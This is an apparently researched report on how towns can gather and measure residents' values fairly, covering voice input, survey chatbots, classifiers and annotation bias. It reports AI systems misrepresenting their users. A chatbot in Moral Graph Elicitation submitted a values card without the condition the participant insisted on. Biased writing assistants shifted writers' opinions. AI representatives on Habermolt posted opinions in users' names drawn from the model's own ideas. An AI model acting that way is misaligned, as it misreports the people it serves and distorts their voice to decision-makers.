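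### Speaking instead of typing

Speaking removes the need to spell, and people say a lot more than they type. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), 214 people spoke to an AI interviewer and 354 typed. The speakers produced 609 words on average, about twice as many as the typists. Speaking also seemed less tiring, although many participants still preferred to type. The word counts cover only interviews that passed a length filter, so they may leave out the people who said least.

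A longer answer doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more evidence. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which spoken answers to follow-up questions had about three times as many words as written ones but mentioned only 0.3 more themes, or about one extra theme for every three participants. That gain is worth having, since a short answer may contain only one theme, but it is far smaller than the word counts suggest. An analyst who treats length as a sign of conviction would be badly misled.

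People may also be less frank when they speak than when they type. The same review cites a 2015 experiment that randomly assigned 634 people to different kinds of interview, and those interviewed by text disclosed more socially undesirable information. A resident who opposes a wind farm because of who would profit from it might type that but not say it aloud in a library.

Software then has to turn the recording into text, and it doesn't do this equally well for everyone. The usual measure is the word error rate,

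WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the person actually said. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with Black and white Americans through the systems of five large technology companies. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers.

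Suppose someone answers "We can do it ourselves," and each word has an independent 35 percent chance of being transcribed wrongly. The whole sentence would be correct about 12 percent of the time. If the chance were 19 percent, it would be correct about 35 percent of the time. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only illustrative. People who say little depend most on accurate transcription, because a long answer usually repeats its point, whereas losing "ourselves" from this one removes the value it expresses.

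Those systems are six years old, and today's are better, but a low average error rate can still hide a high one for speakers of a local dialect or recent learners of the language. A town can check by having people transcribe a few dozen recordings from each group by hand, then comparing the system's transcripts with theirs to calculate each group's error rate. It should also show each speaker the transcript or play it back, though reading it will be hard for someone who chose to speak because she reads poorly.

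### Follow-up questions and human help

When a resident types "We can do it ourselves", a good interviewer asks what would be good about that. Survey chatbots are designed to do the same. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) compares several styles of follow-up question, each based on what the participant has just written. In principle, this is well suited to people who write little, because they can give their reasons a piece at a time.

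Follow-up questions may not help the people who need them most. Holland and Christian (2009), in *The Influence of Topic Interest and Interactive Probing*, added an automatic follow-up to open questions in a web survey. Answers improved mainly among people who were already very interested in the topic, and even more people skipped the follow-up than the original question. Today's chatbots ask far better questions, but each one still requires more typing. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that open questions can already be so burdensome that people skip them or give minimal answers. Even the willing participants in *AI Conversational Interviewing* typed shorter and shorter replies after about the tenth exchange.

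Follow-up questions increase articulacy bias if they double what an interested graduate writes but draw nothing from someone who skipped the first question. An organiser can check for this by comparing how much text each group adds after a follow-up.

A human helper can see that someone is confused, explain the form, and write down the answer more easily than a chatbot can. She can also change the setting, as Leon's interviewer did by sitting on the floor with him. But she costs money, and she may tidy up an answer or steer it. If a man says "they'll only mess it up again", she might write "concerned about the municipality's track record", which sounds like a comment about competence when he may have meant that nobody listened to him. Helpers should write down the exact words, read them back, and never offer examples of reasons.

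### A chatbot that writes a card for each value

Moral Graph Elicitation is the most fully documented attempt to draw out people's values in conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, to find values that should guide how a chatbot responds to difficult requests. They tried it on 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation.

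A participant first picks one of three requests to ChatGPT, which come from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and somebody asking what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies, then tries to find out what the participant herself pays attention to when she makes a similar choice. If she answers with a slogan, the chatbot can ask what good thing the slogan protects. If she is stuck, it can ask for a story from her own life or about someone she admires.

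The method counts only some of these considerations as part of a value. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, and you check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second check concerns something you care about for its own sake, so only that one is part of a value.

The chatbot turns what remains into a card with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to pay attention to. If an existing card appears to express the same value, the participant sees that one instead. She can ask for changes until she is satisfied.

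She then looks at other people's cards and reads three short stories, also by GPT-4, each about someone who used to act on one card and now acts on another. For each story, she decides whether the person became wiser. When enough participants agree that the person did, the software draws an arrow from the first card to the second, and the resulting network is the moral graph. A version of PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages, then finds the cards that come out as wisest, giving more weight to arrows from cards that also score well.

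The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants arrived at a card. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their card had a fair place in the graph. On every relevant survey question, participants rated the process higher than comparable groups of 300 rated the two Polis runs. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* adds that Republicans endorsed their cards even more strongly than Democrats did, and that agreement held across genders and ages. It lists income as a factor to test later. Neither publication breaks the results down by education or first language, so they don't show whether the method works for people who write little.

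These are also measures of satisfaction, and a participant may be pleased with a card because it sounds better than anything she would have written, whether or not it is right. The stories were designed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have made participants more likely to agree.

The one complete conversation that the researchers published shows how a card can misrepresent a person's view. A woman who opposed abortion on religious grounds sent seven messages before the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users keep to their religious beliefs. She approved only if the user was a Christian, saying that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the institute's stated goal was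 a single model for everyone. She still said no. When the chatbot asked again, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it submitted the card without the restriction.

This participant was clear, persistent and willing to send ten messages, but the card still left out the condition she cared about most. Someone who writes five words at a time would probably have accepted the first version.

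### AI help with wording

An AI writing assistant might help close the gap between a resident who writes "not worth the diesel" and a neighbour who writes two paragraphs. Sharoff suggests that language models can turn a personal story into the kind of structured argument that institutions expect, so that officials take it seriously. But the argument may no longer be the resident's own once a model has rewritten it.

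The largest test of this is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, and for each proposal listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph and wrote its own paragraph, which the participant could edit. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs and judged the writers, without knowing which paragraphs AI had helped write.

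Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and, by 23 points on a 100-point scale, more informative. The odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were four times as high. The help also seemed to make writers more alike in how confident they appeared. Those who had seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18 points, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Chance would explain some of this contrast, because a paragraph that readers happen to underrate tends to be followed by one they rate higher. But the overall spread in apparent confidence also shrank, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

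AI help narrows gaps in verbal skill, but it also changed what readers thought the writers believed. With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their politics, more optimistic and less angry. Most writers had said they wouldn't want their views to look more extreme, yet writers edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63 percent of the time. Warning writers about the distortions made no difference, nor did telling the model to preserve their position. Training another model to select less distorting drafts helped, but writers liked the results less.

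The distortions were about twice as large when the AI worked from only a rating or bullet points as when it improved or rewrote a full paragraph. When a person provides little text, the resulting paragraph consists mostly of reasons the model supplied for holding that opinion. This is worse for value inference than a blank answer, because an analyst can't see that the fluent paragraph contains almost nothing from the resident.

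Even rewriting a complete text can remove evidence. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish or rephrase texts by people who had also filled in psychological questionnaires. They then tested how well classifiers could predict the writers' traits, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

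| What the classifier predicts | Random guessing | Original text | Rewritten text | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concerns | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Political affiliation | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |

Rewriting removed about half of what the text had revealed about moral concerns, measured by how much better classifiers did than guessing. The raw drop looks small because guessing alone would achieve much of the original score. The classifiers also tended to err in one direction, attributing stronger moral concerns to people whose texts had been rewritten than those people had reported.

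Some signals survived rewriting. Texts by people who cared about purity still contained more religious words, but the link between fairness and words about authority disappeared. In a separate part of the research, nearly nine in ten rewritten texts scored above 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, so an organiser who checks only that the meaning is intact could miss this loss. However, the models were older, and the classifiers had learned from original texts. Training a classifier on rewritten texts might recover part of the signal.

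Writing assistants can also change the writer's opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant was secretly biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom didn't notice the bias. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

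The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so an ordinary one should have less effect. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a mechanism that doesn't depend on deliberate bias. When AI suggestions appeared at the cursor, people stopped searching their memories for something to say and reacted to the suggestions instead. A resident who finds writing hard has more reason than most to accept the first suggestion.

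The safest arrangement is to collect and save a resident's own words before any assistant helps her, and to infer her values from those. She can then get help writing something for officials or neighbours to read if she wants it. The polished version doesn't affect the inference because the analysts don't use it.

### AI representatives

Habermolt, a public website, removes even more of the work by having an AI agent take part in discussions on a person's behalf (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). The agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file that serves as its memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed group statements. A weekly email shows the user one recent action, usually the one another model rates as most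 likely to misrepresent her.

This is attractive for a person with little time or confidence, since one conversation could give her a say in dozens of decisions, but the opinions may not be hers. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike, with an average similarity score of 0.745, than those written after an interview about the specific topic, which averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users.

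Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. This suggests that collecting more background information may not solve the problem, and that the model relies on its own ideas about a topic when the user hasn't discussed it. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar opinions may sometimes be accurate.

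Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site, only 8 had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions. But correcting an agent means reading a paragraph, noticing what is wrong and explaining the error, which are the tasks that people with low articulacy find hardest. A correction changed the agent's future opinions but not its earlier ones on similar topics.

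A town shouldn't count such opinions as evidence of what residents value unless each resident has discussed that topic with the agent and approved the result. Otherwise it would be counting the model's opinion many times under different residents' names.

### A plan for a town of mixed literacy

Suppose a town has to choose among four energy plans. Many residents read slowly, and sizeable groups speak Polish or Arabic at home. Two weeks before the consultation opens, helpers record about thirty conversations at the library, a language class and a food bank. The organisers pick short statements from these conversations, in the speakers' own words, for the voting stage. Each participant then goes through the same steps on a phone, on a library tablet or with a helper.

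1. **Language and format.** The first screen has a button for each language and three pictures, for reading, listening and talking to a helper. She can switch at any point. Every text is in short sentences with a recording by a human speaker.
2. **Choice.** She sees the four plans, each with a picture, a price and two sentences. She drags ten counters onto the plans she likes. The screen shows how many are left, so she needn't add anything up. This comes first so that somebody who gives up later has still left some evidence.
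3. **Reason.** For the plan with the most counters, the screen asks "What made you choose this?" She can type or speak in any language, or press "skip". There are no examples or suggested words.
4. **One follow-up.** If she answered, a chatbot or helper quotes her words and asks one question about them, such as "You said 'we can do it ourselves'. What would be good about that?" If she skipped, she goes straight to the voting.
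5. **Votes.** She hears or reads twelve statements from other residents and answers "agree", "disagree", "not sure" or "I don't understand". Several of the statements set one value against another. They come after her own reason so that they can't supply it.
6. **Check.** The screen shows and plays back what she said or wrote. If the town translated it, she also hears the translation turned back into her language. She can correct it, record it again or delete it.
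7. **Optional help.** If she wants to post a comment on the town's public page, an assistant can now help her write it. The town labels that text as AI-assisted and leaves it out of the analysis.

A resident who speaks Arabic and reads little in any language might choose the listening option, put seven counters on the plan that residents would run, and record a one-sentence reason on her phone. She then votes on twelve statements, two of which are about the trade-off between local control and price. Those two votes help the town tell which of these values matters more to her, which her counters left unclear. If her neighbour skips the reason, the town still has the neighbour's counters and votes.

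The town stores the original recording or text along with the language, the format and whether a helper was present. It also records whether someone skipped the question asking for a reason or left before reaching it, so that analysts can tell the two apart. Analysts need all of this to read the answers fairly. A spoken answer of sixty words and a typed one of thirty may contain the same amount of evidence, and a classifier trained only on typed Dutch may miss the values expressed in transcripts and translations.

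## Labelling values in a text and correcting the errors

Once a town has collected its comments, someone has to mark which values each one expresses. A person can do this for a few dozen comments, but for several thousand an organiser will probably use a program called a value classifier. Classifiers make mistakes, and some of the standard corrections make comparisons between groups less accurate.

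### How classifiers find values

The oldest method of labelling values in a text is a word list. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary has 295 words, each assigned to a moral concern such as care or fairness. A sentence's fairness score is the share of its words that appear on the fairness list, so anyone can see why it got that score. But a word list can miss a value expressed in other words. A list for self-determination would probably include "freedom" and "independence", and a resident who writes "We can do it ourselves" uses neither.

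*Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* (Stecker and Hopp, 2025) compared word lists with newer tools on 810 manifestos. The two versions of the moral foundations dictionary, a word list, gave most sentences a score of zero. Although all the tools were based on the same theory, their results barely correlated, and some produced opposite results on whether culturally conservative parties talk more about fairness. The manifestos averaged nearly 1,200 sentences each. Since the results diverged even on texts that long, a word list is unlikely to measure values reliably in a text of five words.

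To train a classifier, people label thousands of sentences by hand, and a language-processing model learns which patterns of wording go with which value. For each new sentence, it gives a probability for each value. It can recognise a value without any particular keyword, but how well it does so depends on the examples. A classifier trained on newspaper prose will have had few examples like "they'll only mess it up again".

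The newest method is to give a large language model a list of values and ask which ones a text expresses, with no training examples. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 16 datasets, with texts averaging from 8 to 109 words, and found that asking about all the values in one prompt worked much better than asking about each separately. On Reddit comments, the F1 score for authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasons did not improve results significantly. The prompted models did worse than a trained classifier on the kind of text it was trained on, but better on other kinds. This makes them more suitable for a town, which rarely has thousands of labelled comments to train a classifier on.

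Context can help too, because people often imply a value without naming it. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, gave classifiers the whole document around each sentence. This raised the F1 scores of trained classifiers by 2.5 to 3.8 points out of 100, but didn't consistently help prompted language models.

A five-word comment has no surrounding document, but an analyst can give the model the survey question and the name of the policy so that it can work out what "it" refers to in the comment. She should leave out how many points the resident gave the policy. Otherwise the label will partly reflect the choice, and a method that later combines labels with choices will count the choice twice.

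### Missed values and unwritten values

A classifier can miss a value that the text expresses, for example by finding no value in "We can do it ourselves". The text can also omit a value that the person holds, as when the farmer wrote "not worth the diesel" and didn't mention the lapwings. Checking labels against the text reveals only the first kind of error, so anyone who checks a cost label against the farmer's comment will record it as correct.

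Analysts often overlook the difference between how often a group mentions a value and how important that value is to the group. A beginners' tutorial from GESIS, a German social science institute, suggests identifying the values important to a group by classifying the group's texts and plotting how often each value appears. This method is reasonable for a political party's manifesto, which professionals write to advertise the party's values. Applied to residents' comments, it would treat every value the residents didn't write about as unimportant.

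Besides looking at choices, researchers can find unwritten values by asking people to pick them from a list. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), participants selected and ranked the values behind their own answers, and a language model only sorted these into Schwartz's ten categories. Participants had to read the options but didn't have to put their values into words.

A labeller who has only a text to go on needs a way to record that it contains no evidence about a value. *Value Faces* (2026) has a language model rate how strongly a person demonstrates each value in a conversation, from 1 to 5, and enter −1 if there is no relevant text. A low rating with strong evidence means that the person rejected the value or acted against it. The prompt in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) requires the model to choose three of ten values for every text, and the researchers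 count an empty answer as a failure. That is fine for a recognition test, but a town that used the same prompt would get three values even for a resident who wrote only "no comment".

Some labelling instructions are unfair to people who write little. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses a prompt under which naming a value, such as "security" or "tradition", doesn't count as evidence for it. The researchers wrote this rule for rating chatbots' answers, where it makes sense because a chatbot can claim to support benevolence without recommending anything kind. If the same rule were applied to a consultation, a resident whose whole comment is "security" would get a low score, while a neighbour who wrote a paragraph about street lighting would get a high one.

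The human labels that classifiers learn from have gaps as well. In *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), 66 experts labelled news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. They were trained to put explicit values ahead of implied ones and to look for a single dominant value in ambiguous cases. Passages they left unmarked counted as expressing no value. These rules make the labels more consistent, but a classifier trained on those labels also learns to ignore hints, which may be all that a short comment contains.

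Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, estimated that human annotators missed an average of 52.7 percent of the moral concerns in a text, while three language models missed 19.4 percent. Because nobody knows the true labels, they used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement with the others, across more than 250,000 annotations of tweets, Reddit comments and news. No annotator marked any moral concern in a post asking whether the French president should "dispose of the Algerian dictator", but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, fairness and authority. An independent expert sided with the AI on most of a selection of such posts.

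The language models also had a higher false positive rate than people, at 16.1 percent compared with 10.1 percent. This matters a lot when a value is rare. If 10 texts in 100 express it, a model with these error rates would correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 14 of the other 90. The total of about 22 would be more than twice the true number, and most of the marked texts would not express the value. A sensitive classifier detects more of the values that brief writers express, but analysts can't rely on its raw counts.

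### Turning probabilities into counts

A classifier reports a value when the probability it assigns to that value reaches a set threshold. If it gives the comment "We can do it ourselves" a probability of 0.3 for self-determination, it will report that value at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, measured how much the threshold matters. They took a classifier about as good as the best entries in a standard competition on English text. They then compared its counts for 19 values with the ValuesML experts' labels, using 14,569 sentences kept out of training. The sentences came from documents in nine languages and were machine-translated into English unless they were originally in English.

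The classifier found 39 percent too few mentions of values with the default threshold of 0.5, and 28 percent too many with the threshold that gave the best benchmark score. The benchmark uses F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a sentence unlabelled, so labelling generously improves the score for a rare value. The tuned threshold fell between 0.23 and 0.29, and only about a fifth of the tuning sentences with probabilities in that range expressed the value.

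A better rule is to set each value's threshold so that the classifier reports the value as often as annotators did in a labelled sample. Its false reports and misses then cancel out in the total. This rule brought the overall count within 1 percent of the experts' and barely changed the benchmark score. But the totals for individual languages were still off by 16.5 percent on average, and by as much as 45 percent. A town could therefore get the wrong total for its Polish speakers even if the total for all its residents was right.

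Large language models often return labels without probabilities, so there is no threshold to adjust. Yeste and Rosso also tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024. It overcounted mentions by 61 to 86 percent when they prompted it with examples, and undercounted them by 54 percent when they trained it on the labelled sentences. Today's models are far stronger, but a town should still check their counts against comments that people have labelled.

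Thresholds probably put short comments at a disadvantage. When a text contains few clues, a well-calibrated classifier gives each value a probability close to its overall frequency. In the ValuesML texts, a value appears on average in about 3 percent of sentences, far below either threshold. So a short comment gets no label unless its few words are very clear.

Length matters even when the classifier handles every sentence equally well. Suppose it finds each mention of a value half the time, independently of the others. It will detect the value in 50 percent of comments that mention it once and in 94 percent (1 − 0.5⁴) of comments that mention it four times. The real gap is probably smaller, because people tend to repeat their own phrasing and the classifier may miss the same phrase each time. Long comments also produce more false positives. With a false positive rate of 5 percent per sentence,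 four sentences that don't express a value have a 19 percent chance of producing at least one report of it.

### Why real differences shrink

Errors in the total don't necessarily carry over to comparisons between groups, so those need a separate check. Let π be the share of a group's texts that express a value, tpr the classifier's true positive rate and fpr its false positive rate. The share it reports, c, is made up of the texts it finds and the texts it marks by mistake:

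c = tpr × π + fpr × (1 − π) = fpr + (tpr − fpr) × π

If the error rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one group's count from the other's removes the first fpr:

c₁ − c₂ = (tpr − fpr) × (π₁ − π₂)

Classification errors therefore multiply the real difference between two sets of texts by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Yeste and Rosso, who credit the result to George Forman, give an example in which a value appears in 14 percent of manifesto sentences and 6 percent of news sentences. With a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the measured rates are 11.3 and 7.7 percent. Their average is almost right, but the difference has fallen from 8 points to 3.6, which is 0.45 × 8.

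In their data, the measured differences between languages were 58 percent of their real size, even when the thresholds matched the annotators' frequencies. The classifier detected only 49 percent of the 126 differences that were statistically clear in the experts' labels. In a consultation, shrinkage like this would make two neighbourhoods with quite different priorities look very similar.

The classifier's labels showed almost the full differences in value use between manifestos and news, but only because a second error cancelled the first. The classifier falsely detected a value more often in the genre that used it more. For the value that covers equality and justice for everyone, it wrongly marked 8.1 percent of the manifesto sentences that didn't express it, compared with 2.8 percent of such news sentences. It correctly marked 55 percent of the manifesto sentences that did express the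 value and 41 percent of such news sentences. These errors may not cancel out in other texts.

### How unequal errors create false gaps

Error rates are likely to differ between people who write easily and people who don't, for example because language models are less accurate on some dialects. Suppose 40 percent of the people in each of two groups hold a value, and everyone who holds it expresses it in their comment. If the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.7 for the fluent writers and 0.4 for the hesitant ones, and a false positive rate of 0.05 for both, it will report the value in 0.7 × 40 + 0.05 × 60 = 31 percent of the fluent writers' comments and 0.4 × 40 + 0.05 × 60 = 19 percent of the hesitant writers'. The results show a gap of 12 points even though the value is equally common in both groups.

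The textbook correction rearranges the formula for the count:

π = (c − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

If an analyst measures the error rates only for the two groups combined, with equal numbers of comments from each, she will use a true positive rate of 0.55. Her corrected estimates will be (31 − 5) / 0.5 = 52 percent for the fluent writers and (19 − 5) / 0.5 = 28 percent for the hesitant ones.

| | Fluent writers | Hesitant writers | Gap |
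|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that express the value | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Classifier's count | 31% | 19% | 12 points |
| Count corrected with pooled error rates | 52% | 28% | 24 points |
| Count corrected with each group's own rates | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The pooled correction doubles the false gap because it divides both counts by 0.5. It also brings the overall average to 40 percent, so an analyst who checked only the total would think the correction had worked. Using each group's own true positive rate removes the gap, since 26 / 0.65 and 14 / 0.35 both equal 40.

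Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in real texts. Correcting with pooled error rates made the differences between manifestos and news 2.6 to 3.9 times their real size. The largest difference, on equality and justice, grew from 10 points to 30.

Even a perfect correction recovers only the values people express in their comments. Suppose that half of the hesitant writers who hold the value never mention it, so that only 20 percent of the group's comments express it. The classifier would report 12 percent, and correcting with the group's own rates would raise this to 20. A person checking the labels against the comments would find nothing wrong, but the group would still appear to hold the value half as often as it does.

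### Labelling some texts from every group by hand

Correcting each group with its own error rates works in theory, but estimating those rates takes a lot of labelled text. When Yeste and Rosso tried it, the results were too noisy to show any of the nine clear differences between manifestos and news.

In another method, prediction-powered inference, the analyst uses the classifier to estimate the share of a group's texts that express a value, then corrects that estimate by the classifier's average error on the group's human-labelled texts. If annotators found a value in 40 of 100 hesitant writers' comments and the classifier detected it in 19 of the same 100, the analyst would add 21 percentage points to the classifier's estimate for the whole group. Recalibrating the classifier's probabilities separately for each group worked about as well.

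With about 58 labelled documents per language, both methods detected 86 percent of the clear differences between languages, compared with 49 percent for the classifier's counts. With about 22, prediction-powered inference detected 60 percent, compared with 51 percent for the counts. With about 6, it did worse than the counts. Yeste and Rosso therefore recommend labelling at least about 20 documents from every group. For smaller samples, analysts can divide the differences by the shrinkage measured on labelled texts. This restores their average size but makes individual differences less accurate.

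Twenty comments would not be enough for a town. The documents in this research averaged 28 sentences, so 20 of them contain more than 500, while a resident's comment may contain only one. An analyst probably needs fewer than 500 comments, because comments from different people are more informative than the same number of sentences from a single article, but a few hundred per group is a more realistic target.

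When a classifier handles a group badly, it may add little to what hand-labelling alone provides. With 100 labelled comments from the hesitant writers in the example above, the usual formulas for sampling error imply that correcting with the group's own error rates would typically leave the estimate off by about 10 points, and prediction-powered inference by about 5. Ignoring the classifier and using the share among the 100 labelled comments would also leave it off by about 5 points. A town that has 300 comments from Arabic speakers, and a classifier that handles them badly, might as well pay people to read them all.

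Yeste and Rosso tested news articles and party manifestos, not citizens' comments, and most of the writers were presumably professionals. A different team labelled the texts in each language. The French and English teams found a value in 30 percent of sentences, and the Hebrew team in 86 percent. The differences between languages therefore partly reflect differences between annotators, and a correction based on each team's labels reproduces that team's labelling habits.

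The same could happen in a town. If the annotators also misread hesitant writers, correcting the classifier to match their labels will make the misreading look accurate. At least one annotator for each group should know its language or dialect well. Each annotator should also label some comments from other groups, in translation if necessary, so that the town can distinguish differences between annotators from differences between residents.

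### When annotators disagree

Even careful readers often see different values in the same comment. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to label 50 of the reasons that residents gave in the Súdwest-Fryslân survey. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The sample was small and the annotators had 20 value categories to choose from, but kappa was only 0.01 for the values behind a comment, compared with 0.51 for its topic.

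Training helps annotators agree. After lessons, practice exercises and regular meetings, the ValuesML experts scored 0.49 on a similar scale. But that figure covers only passages that both annotators had marked, so it leaves out cases where one found a value and the other found none. For short comments, those may be the most important disagreements.

Annotators may also project their own values onto a text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values. For 8 of the values, including achievement and personal security, how much a person held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. If most of the people labelling a consultation are ambitious graduates, they may see achievement in comments whose writers meant something else. The annotators who labelled the arguments used in *Will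 Annotators Disagree?* (2025) all had a Western background, so a classifier trained on those labels would learn only from Western readers.

Projects usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which can increase articulacy bias. Suppose each of three annotators independently notices a value in 70 percent of the fluent writers' comments that express it, and in 40 percent of the hesitant writers'. A majority will notice it in 78 percent of the fluent writers' comments but only 35 percent of the hesitant writers', so the gap grows from 30 points to 43. Counting a value when any annotator sees it raises the detection rates to 97 and 78 percent, which narrows the gap to 19 points. But it also raises a false positive rate of 5 percent per annotator to 14 percent overall. A majority vote can also overrule the only annotator who speaks the writer's dialect.

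Recent research tries to model each annotator instead of averaging their labels. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) extends a trained classifier with a component that learns the labelling habits of 23 people who had annotated tweets. Some of these people, for example, tended to report no moral content. The average F1 score for predicting an individual's labels rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. The improvement was largest for authority, loyalty and purity, the concerns the annotators agreed on least.

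Epstein and colleagues did something similar with 25 calibration questions per person. They compared two people's ratings of a post using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both sets of ratings put the 19 values in the same order.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
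| The same model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

This measure understates agreement, because many posts express almost no values and small changes in a rating can reorder the whole list. The comparison between rows is more informative, and it shows that people agreed with the adjusted model more than with one another. At least some of their disagreement is therefore consistent enough to predict.

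Dobrinoiu and colleagues got a similar result with the Dutch comments. They asked a language model to predict which values an annotator would mark in a comment. Its average F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.35 when they showed it how that annotator had labelled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of ten comments, including that one. Giving it only one of the four kinds of label did not consistently improve the score.

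These models predict what a particular reader will see in a comment, which is not the same as what its writer values. They are useful for finding comments that readers would interpret differently, but not for deciding which reader is right. They also don't help much when a town needs one label per comment. The version of Ren and colleagues' model that best predicted individual annotators' labels did worse than an ordinary classifier at predicting their combined label, partly because it had to guess how people would label kinds of tweets they had never labelled before.

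When annotators disagree about which value a text expresses, as when a person's reasons and choices conflict, it is best to ask the writer, or to record both readings if the writer can't be asked. If two annotators read "We can do it ourselves" as self-determination and three read it as cooperation, recording only the majority's answer would turn an uncertain reading of five words into a definite statement about the writer's values.

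## How much results change with education, first language and dialect

A classifier that detects values less often in hesitant writers' comments will report false gaps between groups. The size of those gaps depends on the classifier's real error rates for each group, which apparently nobody has published. A direct test would need texts by people who differ in education, first language or dialect, and a separate measure of each person's values. The collection of Facebook posts and moral questionnaires comes close, but Sourati and colleagues describe its users only by age and gender. Yeste and Rosso compared documents in nine languages, which doesn't show how a classifier treats someone writing in a second language.

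The effect of annotators' backgrounds is just as uncertain. The annotators for *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset of hate speech labelled for moral concerns, had more formal education than average and came from richer households. The researchers also recorded annotators' first and second languages, but left it to future work to test whether any of this changes the labels.

What remains is indirect evidence from tasks that resemble value inference to different degrees.

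### Stance and core values

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its writer is for or against something. A program that misreads a writer's stance because of their style could easily misread their values too. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five language models, including GPT-3.5, on posts whose stance was already known.

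Dubreuil and colleagues tested for dialect bias using tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. A program classified 339 of about 20,900 tweets as African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak, and they compared these with equal numbers of tweets in standard American English. The average gap in the true positive rate ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral, a small open model. This average counts gaps in either direction as positive, so chance pushes it above zero. If the 339 tweets were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, random variation alone would produce an average of roughly 0.05. Dubreuil and colleagues saw very little dialect bias, apart from one older model that tended to read African American English as opposition to Trump.

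They also grouped posts by a standard readability score:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Short words and short sentences give a high score. "We can do it ourselves" scores about 100, well inside the easiest group, which starts at 80. The average gaps between these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, and were larger than those for dialect in four of the five models. On marijuana, several models tended to classify simple posts as supporting it and complex posts as opposing it, and Mistral's true positive rate for opposition was about 0.4 lower for simple posts than for the rest. Someone who opposed marijuana in plain words could therefore be counted as supporting it. But if simple posts were as common on this topic as in the whole collection, Mistral's figure rests on only about 20 posts. Simple posts may also be vaguer, so the gap might not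 come from style alone.

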